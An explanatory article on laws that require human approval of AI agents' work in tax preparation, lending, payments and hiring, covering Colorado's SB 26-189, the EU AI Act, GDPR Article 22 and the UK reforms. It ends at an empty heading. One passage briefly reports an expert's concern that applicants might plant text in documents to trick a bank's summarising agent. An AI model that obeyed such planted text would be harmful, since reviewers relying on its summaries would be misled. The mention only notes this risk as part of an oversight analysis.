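# Human approval requirements for AI use in tax filing, lending, payments and employment decisions

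## What does it mean to require human approval of an AI system's work?

A human approval requirement is a rule that a person must take part in work done by an AI system. The person may have to agree before the system acts, reconsider a decision afterwards, or sign for the result. Some of these rules are much older than AI (paid preparers have long had to sign the US tax returns they prepare), while legislators wrote others with AI in mind. The rules now affect ordinary offices in practice because software can finish jobs it once only helped with.

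The software whose work needs approval is usually an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through other software, for example by sending a form or a payment. A system that finds a tax rule, applies it to a client's papers and fills in the return is an agent, but a chatbot that only summarises the rule when someone asks is not.

A company that prepares tax returns and makes small loans might use an AI agent to sort incoming enquiries, draft a client's tax return, score a loan applicant, pay a supplier's invoice and rank forty job candidates, all in a single morning. Who must approve each of these tasks?

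Generally, nobody has to approve how an AI system sorts enquiries, where a mistake usually wastes an hour. If a US office charges to prepare a tax return, a preparer and the client must both sign it. For loans, US law lets software refuse an applicant but requires the lender to give the true reasons, while in the European Union an applicant refused by software alone can generally ask for a person to review the decision. Whether someone must approve an invoice payment depends mostly on the company's own rules and its contract with its bank. For hiring, the requirements vary by country, US state and even city, and can depend on whether anyone does more than read the top of the system's list of candidates.

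The office here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, rather than the one that built it. Many of the duties in these fields fall on the deployer. For example, a lender must give a refused applicant an explanation regardless of who built the model.

### What agents do in these four areas

Most professional firms did not yet use agents when 2026 began. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax, corporate risk and government. Only 15% said their organisation used agentic tools (14% in tax firms), though another 53% said theirs was planning or considering it. Those figures are probably low by now, since vendors have since released many agents.

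*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which accountants corrected tax returns drafted by an AI agent and approved the final filings. The agent, Tax AI, processed 7,000 US returns for firms in the Crete accounting network. It extracts figures from the client papers that accountants upload and enters them in the tax software. Its builders, OpenAI and Thrive Holdings, report that it saves about a third of preparation time and that its drafts are up to 97% accurate. At launch, only a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Six weeks later 86% did, which still left about one return in seven below that mark. The builders measure accuracy against the return as filed, so a mistake that the accountant also missed counts as a correct field. By October, established tax software also had an agent that prepares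 work for a professional to review. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) presents that agent as a stronger starting point for the review.

Mortgage lending has a similar arrangement at TD Bank Group, a Canadian bank that began using its first AI agent in January 2026. The agent reads the applicant's identity documents, account statements and proof of income, checks them for inconsistencies and writes a summary. A credit adjudicator, the employee who decides the application, then acts on that summary. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026), the agent does in minutes what used to take a person 15 hours. AI use is also spreading in business lending, where PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without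 updating their own rules.

An agent that pays invoices does more, because it acts on the outside world. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports on a trial by the payments company BILL with Visa and Billtrust. Many suppliers want customers to pay through the supplier's own website, so somebody has to enter the payment there. In the trial, an agent does this from start to finish. It pays only invoices that the buyer has already approved, and the buyer keeps control of that approval (Radar Digital, *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents*, 2026).

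Hiring is harder to examine from outside because employers publish little about how their software ranks people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in California, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's recruiting software and that all of them rejected him. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. The timing of the email makes it hard to believe that a person read that application carefully, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

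### Four forms of the requirement

People say "a human has to approve it" about rules that have little in common. These rules take four legal forms, the last of which does not require a human.

*Prior approval* is a rule that a person must decide or consent before an action takes effect. Maryland legislators have proposed such a rule for debt collection. Their bill would require a person to review certain adverse AI-assisted steps before the collector takes them, according to *AI in Financial Services* (2026), a survey by the US law firm Venable. The purpose is to stop errors before they become harder to correct. To guard against payment theft, companies have for decades had one employee prepare a payment and another release it. A company can unintentionally lose this safeguard when it uses an AI agent. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns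 that giving one agent access to email, purchasing, the accounts and the payment system may put all of the company's controls under a single identity.

*Review on request* gives the affected person a right to have a human reconsider a decision already made. California's privacy regulations include a right to appeal automated decisions, and businesses must comply with the rules on such decisions from January 2027. The right is narrower for lenders because, according to Venable, it does not cover data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial institutions. Review on request protects individuals against an unjust decision in their own case. For example, a model can be right about most people with an irregular income but wrong about someone who has just signed a five-year contract, and that person is best placed to point out the mistake.

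Under an *accountable signature* rule, a named person signs for a result and is liable for it, however it was produced. The standard example is the US paid tax preparer. The Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners for the Internal Revenue Service, addressed AI in its Alert 2026-19. Without the rule, the accountant could blame the software, the vendor could cite its terms of use, and a client who owed a penalty would have nobody to hold responsible.

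*Duties on the outcome* set requirements for the result but not for how it is reached. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US statute against discrimination in lending, forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, whether a person, a model or both made the decision. Discrimination is the harm best suited to this kind of duty, because it often shows only across thousands of decisions, and a reviewer looking at one file may find nothing odd.

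A lender can therefore operate in the United States with very little human involvement, and some do. Upstart, whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that more than 90% of the loans on its platform involve no human intervention by Upstart. This figure covers only people who received loans, so it doesn't show how often a person reviews refusals, where applicants would want such a review.

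### Why the form matters

A rule requiring a signature does not by itself require anyone to look at each item. CPA Practice Advisor's *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* describes an agent that opens the firm's tax software through a browser, enters the data, runs the diagnostics and flags whatever calls for human judgement. A second agent then compares the return with the source documents and picks out audit-sensitive items for a certified public accountant to sign off. An accountant who reads only those items and signs has met the signature requirement, but is still liable for lines that no person has read. That liability gives the accountant a motive to read more. The strength of the motive depends on the size of the penalty and the odds that someone will find the mistake, and buying an agent changes neither.

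Srinivasan and colleagues report that one senior accountant in the Crete pilot spent 15 hours on tax preparation this year, down from 180 the year before. She used some of the time she saved to call every one of her clients and walk them through their returns. That sounds like a good trade, since much of the saved time was presumably typing. But if a colleague cut the same hours and called no one, the signature on the returns would look the same.

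Review on request has a different weakness, which is that it helps only people who ask for it. To ask, a person has to know that software made the decision, suspect that it was wrong, and have the time and nerve to pursue it. A candidate whom the agent ranked thirty-fifth out of forty may learn only that the job went to someone else. People also don't appeal errors in their favour, such as a loan on terms that are too generous. A company that receives few appeals has therefore learned little about how often its system is wrong.

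Prior approval requires people to review every item, including those nobody would have complained about, and that takes labour. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business, who thought well of TD's project overall, told American Banker that checking an AI model's work can take longer than expected, and that people can get bored and fail to check everything carefully. Even reviewers who do check may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or their own judgement points elsewhere. For example, a reviewer may notice that an income figure seems high but let it stand, presuming that the system has accounted for it.

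The value of human approval also depends on what the approver sees. TD's adjudicator receives a summary that the agent wrote, so unless the adjudicator checks the documents, their judgement is only as good as the summary. Hall raised the possibility that an applicant might plant text in a document to trick the model. A person who reads only the summary would probably miss it.

The timing of an approval also affects what it covers. BILL and Aion, a finance platform for businesses, could both truthfully tell a customer that a person approves every payment, but the approval comes at different stages. In the BILL trial, the buyer approves the invoice before the agent acts, so the approval covers the debt and leaves the steps of the payment to the agent and the technical controls around it. Aion's agent, launched in November 2026, prepares the payment and then stops for approval. According to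 AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a promotional guide, typing "yes" into the chat doesn't approve the payment, and the money moves only when someone with approval rights signs in and releases it.

A major advantage of legal duties on outcomes is that they do not depend on anyone paying attention when a decision is made. However, someone has to check the outcomes later, and in the United States that is less certain than it was. Venable notes that federal regulators are not actively enforcing the theory of disparate impact in lending, under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. That leaves enforcement to private lawsuits and the states, whose laws differ. Texas's AI statute, for example, forbids intentional discrimination and specifies that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

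Complying with one form of rule does not satisfy a rule of another form. A US lender that copied TD's arrangement and had an adjudicator review every file would still have to give each refused applicant accurate reasons, and the adjudicator's agreement with the system would not count as one.

### Who makes the rules

These rules come from several sources that rarely coordinate. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone, in any sector. AI laws, such as the EU AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189, attach duties to particular uses of AI. Sector regulators mostly apply their existing rules and guidance. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services* (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026) reports that US financial agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that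 existing guidance generally applies whether or not a firm uses AI. Professional bodies, such as those for accountants, set standards for their members. Private contracts settle much of the rest, including who may release a payment from a company's account.

In the United States, the balance between these bodies is in dispute. State legislatures have led on AI statutes, and in January 2025 the attorneys general of New Jersey and California each published guidance on how their states' existing laws apply to AI. The White House responded in December 2025 with an executive order that, according to Venable, seeks to limit state regulation through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. An executive order does not repeal a state statute, so a company that lends or hires in several states must still work out what each state requires.

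## Which tasks can be handed over, and which are consequential decisions?

An office can usually hand a task to an AI agent when no consequential decision depends on the output. A consequential decision is one that materially affects whether a person gets work, credit, housing or similar goods, or on what terms.

It is harder to say when a decision "depends" on an output, and laws use different tests. Colorado's test is how much the output contributed to the decision. The European Union's is mainly what the developer built the system to do. US federal agencies must ask whether the output is a principal basis for their action. The same software can therefore be regulated under one law but not under another.

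### Colorado: did the output influence the decision?

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and it applies to decisions businesses make from 1 January 2027 in seven domains: education, employment, residential property, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits, while California's comparable rules reach only businesses above certain revenue or data limits.

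Lending and hiring clearly count as consequential decisions, while tax preparation by a private firm does not. Some payment decisions count and others don't. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines a financial service to include transmitting funds, providing deposit accounts and offering instalment plans. The rules would cover a bank that closes a customer's checking account based on a risk score, but not a company that pays a supplier's invoice, because the company isn't making a decision about a consumer.

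The Act also regulates a broad range of technology, including any tool that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Taken alone, that phrase would cover most office software, so legislators added exclusions. Some exclude specific technologies, such as calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters. Another excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing.

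Other exclusions depend on the kind of decision. The Act excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions and processes, such as "administrative routing" and "customer service triage", but only if they do not materially influence who is eligible for, selected for, charged for or given access to something in a covered domain. This condition is most naturally read as applying to the listed examples too, since a lender could otherwise avoid the Act by calling its refusals "triage". One could argue instead that the legislators listed routing because they thought it never has such an influence.

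An output *materially influences* a decision if it passes both parts of a test:

- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning that it is more than negligible.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Both parts matter because a hiring manager may study a candidate's score closely and still make the same decision she would have made without it.

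A business can use a covered tool without having a person approve each decision first. It must tell people that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of a decision against them, explain the tool's role. They can then ask the business to correct inaccurate data and to provide meaningful human review, as far as review is commercially reasonable. A Colorado lender can therefore hand over even a consequential decision if it gives these notices and has someone ready to reconsider the decision.

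### The unfinished Colorado rules

The Act leaves open how small a factor must be to count as negligible. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is negligible only if its impact is trifling, and being outweighed by other factors does not make it trifling. Under Standard 2, a factor is negligible if it is not a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent information played a "significantly larger role".

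Suppose a loan officer reads six months of bank statements and sees that the applicant spends more than she earns. The officer then sees that a model also gave her a poor score, and refuses the loan. Under Standard 1 the score probably counts, because it confirmed the officer's view and was more than a trivial factor. Under Standard 2 the lender can argue that the statements determined the outcome.

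Lenders preferred Standard 2. AFSA (2026), the trade association for US consumer lenders, argued that Standard 1 would make nearly every model output in a credit process material, even where independent factors drove the decision. The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, and Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, had already judged that this standard would make it easier for a business to place its tool outside the Act. The privacy group EPIC told the department's hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

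The interim draft also keeps a presumption in the consumer's favour. The department will presume that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the consumer, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The August version also applied the presumption to outputs that screened what the decision-maker could see. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

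Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software falls under the presumption, so an accurate tool looks more influential than a bad one. The objection is logically correct, but the presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and only the business has any. A rejected candidate cannot know what the recruiter read before opening the list. Under the interim draft, a business can rebut the presumption by showing that its decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off. In practice, a business that wants to rely on its staff's judgement will need a record of it.

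The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw expected the final text only shortly before that date and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups. The department has offered to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw rightly notes that this offer does not bind it later. Waiting for the final rules is a poor plan because, as Byte Back explains, the Act's core duties start on 1 January whether or not the rules are ready.

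*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April over the 2024 law, and that enforcement is suspended. The suit came before the new Act and challenged the law that the Act replaces, so it is unclear how far any suspension would protect a business in January. Crenshaw and Zweifel-Keegan both treat 1 January as the date the Act takes effect. A business that ignored the Act because of the lawsuit would be taking a risk, because late enforcement could still cover decisions made from 1 January onward.

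### The European Union: what is the system for?

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* AI systems. A stand-alone system is normally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruiting people and evaluating an individual's creditworthiness. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its name) makes this assessment before the system reaches the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it to make a decision.

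The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, interpret the list. They are not binding and may change before adoption, but they are the fullest indication of how the Commission reads the law.

If a provider markets a general-purpose agent as suitable for all kinds of office work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the sales material shows the agent screening job candidates. If an office buys a system that was not high-risk and changes its purpose to one on the high-risk list, the office can acquire the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. A firm could do this without writing any software, for example by telling its email assistant to pick out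 the best applicants.

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk if the system performs one of four types of task. One is enough, but the European Commission reads all of them narrowly. Its draft gives examples of each:

| Exempt task | Examples that qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for; turning scans into text; marking exact duplicates | Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
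| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work; linking conclusions to the evidence | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading; checking completed benefit decisions for quality | Proposing outcomes on live cases, or replacing the earlier assessment without proper human review |
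| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing and searching files; supplying the relevant legal provisions | Evaluating the specific case or recommending an outcome |

In most of these examples, the exempt system handles information and leaves the judging to someone else. For example, sorting school applications by grade uses a fact the applicant supplied, while sorting them by promise would require an opinion about the child.

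A single agent can easily do both procedural work and evaluation. When an agent like the one that summarises mortgage files at TD Bank copies the salary from a payslip into a form, the task looks procedural. If its summary adds that the applicant's income seems unreliable, the agent has evaluated the applicant, and the exemption for preparatory work becomes hard to claim. Similarly, Colorado's exclusion for summaries does not apply once the system produces a recommendation, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

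### Profiling and the human in the loop

Even a system that performs an exempt task stays high-risk if it profiles people. *Profiling*, as defined in the EU's data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how people will behave from their age or height is profiling, but grouping them by those traits isn't necessarily.

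The bar also protects people other than the applicant. The European Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern. Such a system could qualify for an exemption, but this one doesn't because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The bar makes the exemption hard to claim for hiring and personal credit tools, because a tool that estimates whether a person will do a job well or repay a loan is evaluating the traits that the definition lists.

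According to the Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by requiring a person to approve every output, because classification depends on the system's purpose, which human review does not change. Human oversight is also one of the duties that the Act places on high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising to meet that duty removed the others. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

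A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it cannot know whether a buyer's staff will read the files or approve the scores without checking them. If a promise of human review were enough to change the classification, every provider would make one. But disregarding review gives companies less reason to employ an experienced credit officer to check scores against the file, even though a score checked this way is less dangerous than one that goes straight into a refusal letter. California's rules, by contrast, apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so sufficient human involvement takes a system outside them, as Zweifel-Keegan explains.

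The Commission also anticipates that providers might split a system into parts that look harmless on their own. One component might extract data from CVs, another compare the data with the job description, and a third sort the results. If the linked parts together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission assesses them as one system, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate their actions. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision. That will be difficult to show for many AI agents, because people usually buy them to carry a job from one step to the next.

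These duties will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. An employer or lender in the EU therefore has about a year to learn how its suppliers have classified their products. Data protection law already applies.

### US federal agencies: a principal basis

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which classifies federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum binds agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service but not private lenders or employers, though it offers them a useful comparison.

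"Principal basis" is a higher threshold than the one Colorado's statute suggests. Suppose an automated score makes up a tenth of a candidate's total and interviewers' marks make up the rest. That share is more than trifling, so the score would count under Colorado's Standard 1 if it affected the outcome, but it would probably not be a principal basis for the decision. It might not be a substantial factor under Standard 2 either, so the interim draft has moved Colorado a good way towards the federal position.

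One difficulty with all tests based on weight is that the weight can differ from person to person. If software picks 20 files out of 200 and an official chooses among those 20 purely by reading them, the software contributes little to the final choice for those 20 people but is the entire basis of the outcome for the other 180. A business that asks only how its staff reach their final choice will therefore underestimate the influence of any tool used earlier in the process.

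### One enquiry classifier, four results

The company that prepares tax returns and makes small loans uses an agent to sort its enquiries. The agent reads each incoming email and labels it tax, loans, jobs or general. Each department then reads everything it receives. If the agent sends a tax question to the loans team, somebody forwards it, and the client waits an extra day.

Sorting job applications by vacancy is administrative routing under Colorado's Act. In the EU, a general mail sorter isn't intended for any use on the high-risk list. Even if the provider sold it specifically for recruitment, this task would closely resemble sorting school applications by grade, which the Commission gives as an example of a use that isn't high-risk. The company can hand over the sorting without having anyone approve the labels.

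To clear the backlog, the company now also lets the agent send a standard reply to messages labelled "general" and close them. A borrower writes, "I was laid off last week and I don't know what to do about March." The message doesn't mention a loan or a payment plan, so the agent labels it "general", sends a link to the help pages and closes it. The borrower misses the March payment and owes a late fee in April.

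The model may be as accurate as before, but its label now decides the outcome. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action" that relates to a person's access to a financial service, and the Act elsewhere refers to consequential decisions about servicing credit. Closing a request for relief could well qualify, because it in effect refuses the borrower without anyone considering the request. No court or regulator has settled this point. The case for including a short delay is weaker, because the Act's definition of an adverse outcome centres on denying or restricting access and on materially worse terms.

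If the Act does apply, the company owes the borrower an explanation within 30 days. But it doesn't know that it has refused anything, because its records show a general enquiry that the agent answered promptly.

The EU's high-risk rules might not apply when an AI agent misreads an email and a borrower suffers a loss. The high-risk list covers systems intended to evaluate creditworthiness, which the agent was not doing. Colorado's AI law more obviously covers the same loss.

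Suppose the company also holds customers' payment accounts, and a customer reports a transfer she never authorised. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, the company generally has ten business days to investigate an error after receiving notice of it. The agent labels the message "general" and leaves it in a queue that staff read once a fortnight. Nobody has scored the customer or decided anything about her, so this looks like plain routing under the Colorado and EU laws, but the company has still missed a legal deadline. Under Colorado's Act, complying with the Act does not excuse breaking any other law, so the exemption for routing would be no defence.

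The last message is a job application. The applicant hears nothing and cannot tell why the agent dropped it, but the legal result depends on the reason. If a spam filter caught the email, Colorado's Act does not apply, because it excludes spam filtering. If the agent labelled the applicant "unqualified" and the recruiter saw only the remaining applications, the output screened what the decision-maker could see, so the presumption in the August draft would apply. In the EU, a system that the provider intends for this kind of filtering evaluates candidates, so it could hardly qualify for the exemption for procedural tasks.

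### A short test

These laws cannot be merged into a single rule, but four questions pick out most of the tasks that need a closer look:

1. Does the output infer something about a person?
2. Does the result follow from the output?
3. Can the result be undone?
4. Would anyone notice an error?

The first two questions come from the legal texts. Colorado excludes narrow procedural tasks that neither generate an inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision, and the EU's bar on profiling also depends on whether a system evaluates a person. The second question restates Colorado's "affects the outcome" and the federal "principal basis" in plain language. It also reflects the reason for the EU exemptions, that an exempt system should not materially influence the decision.

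The other two questions are practical additions, and a business can't rely on them to show whether a law applies. Reversibility has some legal support. Colorado's draft rules make it one factor in how much human review a business must offer, according to Byte Back, but it is not part of the Act's test of material influence. None of the three texts makes coverage depend on whether someone would notice a mistake, though this matters in an office because people can only correct the errors they find.

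If the answer to both legal questions is no, the task is probably outside these laws, and the business can use the practical questions to decide how closely to watch it. In the payment dispute, the label involved no inference about the customer and no decision, but the task needs close watching because a missed deadline cannot be recovered and nobody was looking for one. If either answer is yes and the matter concerns work, credit or another covered good, the business should check the law of each place where it operates before letting the agent act. One yes is enough, as in the hardship request, where the agent inferred almost nothing about the borrower but its label closed her request.

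Most of the classifier's problems began when the company let it close messages. The test also suggests a simple fix, which is to let it move messages to departments but never close them, and to have a person read every queue each day. The hardship request, the dispute and the job application will then all reach somebody who can act on them. The company still saves most of the sorting time, and nobody has to approve each label.

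## When does a human's involvement count?

A human can take part in a consequential decision before it takes effect, or afterwards if the person affected asks for a review. Enough human involvement beforehand exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules. Colorado's Act and the EU AI Act usually apply even if a human took part, and they set requirements for that human.

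All of these laws need a standard for what a person must do to count as involved, because otherwise an employee who clicks "confirm" without reading anything would qualify.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

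An organisation may let software decide alone under three exceptions: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

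Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines finished in 2018 that a token human approval does not exempt a company. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in 2023, when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in removing drivers.

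### How a credit score became a decision

The guidelines cover a company that scores people and then decides about them, but in consumer lending, one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with that arrangement in a German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the credit information agency involved.

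SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ took the commissioner to court, and the judges in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

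The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold.

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble notes that a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed this, because SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. The judges looked only at how the score came about and did not ask what bank employees did with it.
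3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* Here the banks' behaviour mattered. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Since lenders drew "strongly" on the score, it played "a determining role", and so it affected OQ significantly.

The judges then checked this reading against the purpose of the article. Treating the score itself as the decision closes a gap in OQ's right to an explanation. If the score were only preparation and the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to her, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

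The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency whose scores play this role must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions before it calculates them. SCHUFA might have relied on a German statute, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was enough, because it regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

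The weak point of the ruling is its first step, that a score can be a decision. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, found this step less clear and observed that it depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that follows it but only information at a bank that reads the whole file. The agency would have trouble knowing how each of its customers uses the score. The judgment also gives no percentage for "strongly", so it is hard to say whether the score still counts as a decision if a bank overrules one low score in five.

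A lender that buys scores can't solve the agency's problem by having an employee confirm them, because the score still counts as the decision as long as low scores almost always lead to refusals. It is less certain whether the same reasoning applies when a lender calculates its own scores. The gap in protection arose because one company held the explanation and another made the refusal, and a lender that does both can explain its own refusals. In that case, the question is the older one of whether the employee's involvement was more than a token.

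### What became of the proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission published two proposals under the name Digital Omnibus in November 2025. One amended the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, approved it on 29 June, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports. The other would amend the GDPR, and the institutions are still negotiating it.

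The Commission's GDPR proposal would have rewritten Article 22 and loosened the contract exception, which currently applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. On a strict reading, a lender could hardly ever use the exception, because a loan officer could always have made the decision instead. The Commission wanted to make clear that this possibility does not rule out the exception. The change is a reasonable answer to a real difficulty, but it would also let many more companies use the exception. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, warns that companies could justify automated decisions more easily wherever there is a contract.

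According to EDRi, national governments in the Council deleted the whole change in an early compromise text. By 21 May they had restored part of it in the preamble to a later compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The passage on Article 22 restates the existing right but adds that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also have made.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the position's changes on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations with Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

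The dispute over the contract exception is about when software may decide alone. An employer or lender that relies on a human reviewer to stay outside Article 22 will need to meet the same standard for human involvement whichever version is adopted.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The UK kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. A British lender may now let software refuse applicants without showing that this is necessary for a contract or asking for explicit consent. The lender still needs an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, which can be its own legitimate interests.

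Article 22B still prohibits software from making significant decisions alone when those decisions are based on sensitive data, except under narrow conditions. For all other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement.

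These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so the reviewer's role still matters. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* treats this phrase as central to the new test. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

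The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses this question in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance dated 31 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO wants reviewers to take an active part and have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They must act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the reviewer has no part in the decisions that go unchecked.

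The draft also excludes systems that merely apply a rule set by a human, such as a till that accepts some types of payment card and declines others, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A lender would seem to have a weak argument that this exclusion covers a credit score with a fixed cut-off, even if its credit committee chose the cut-off, because the model's score determines which side of it each applicant falls on. The till's rule depends only on the type of card, which anyone can see.

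The same decision can be significant for one person and not for another. The ICO's example is an automated decision to freeze a bank account, which might inconvenience a customer with savings elsewhere but leave another unable to pay the rent. The ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell these customers apart.

Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that the ICO also interprets "decision" broadly. That brings the British guidance closer to SCHUFA, although British courts need not follow CJEU judgments given after 2020. A credit agency with customers in both Britain and the EU should probably not assume that its British scores count only as preparation for a decision.

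The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so the wording is likely to change further.

### What Colorado requires of a reviewer

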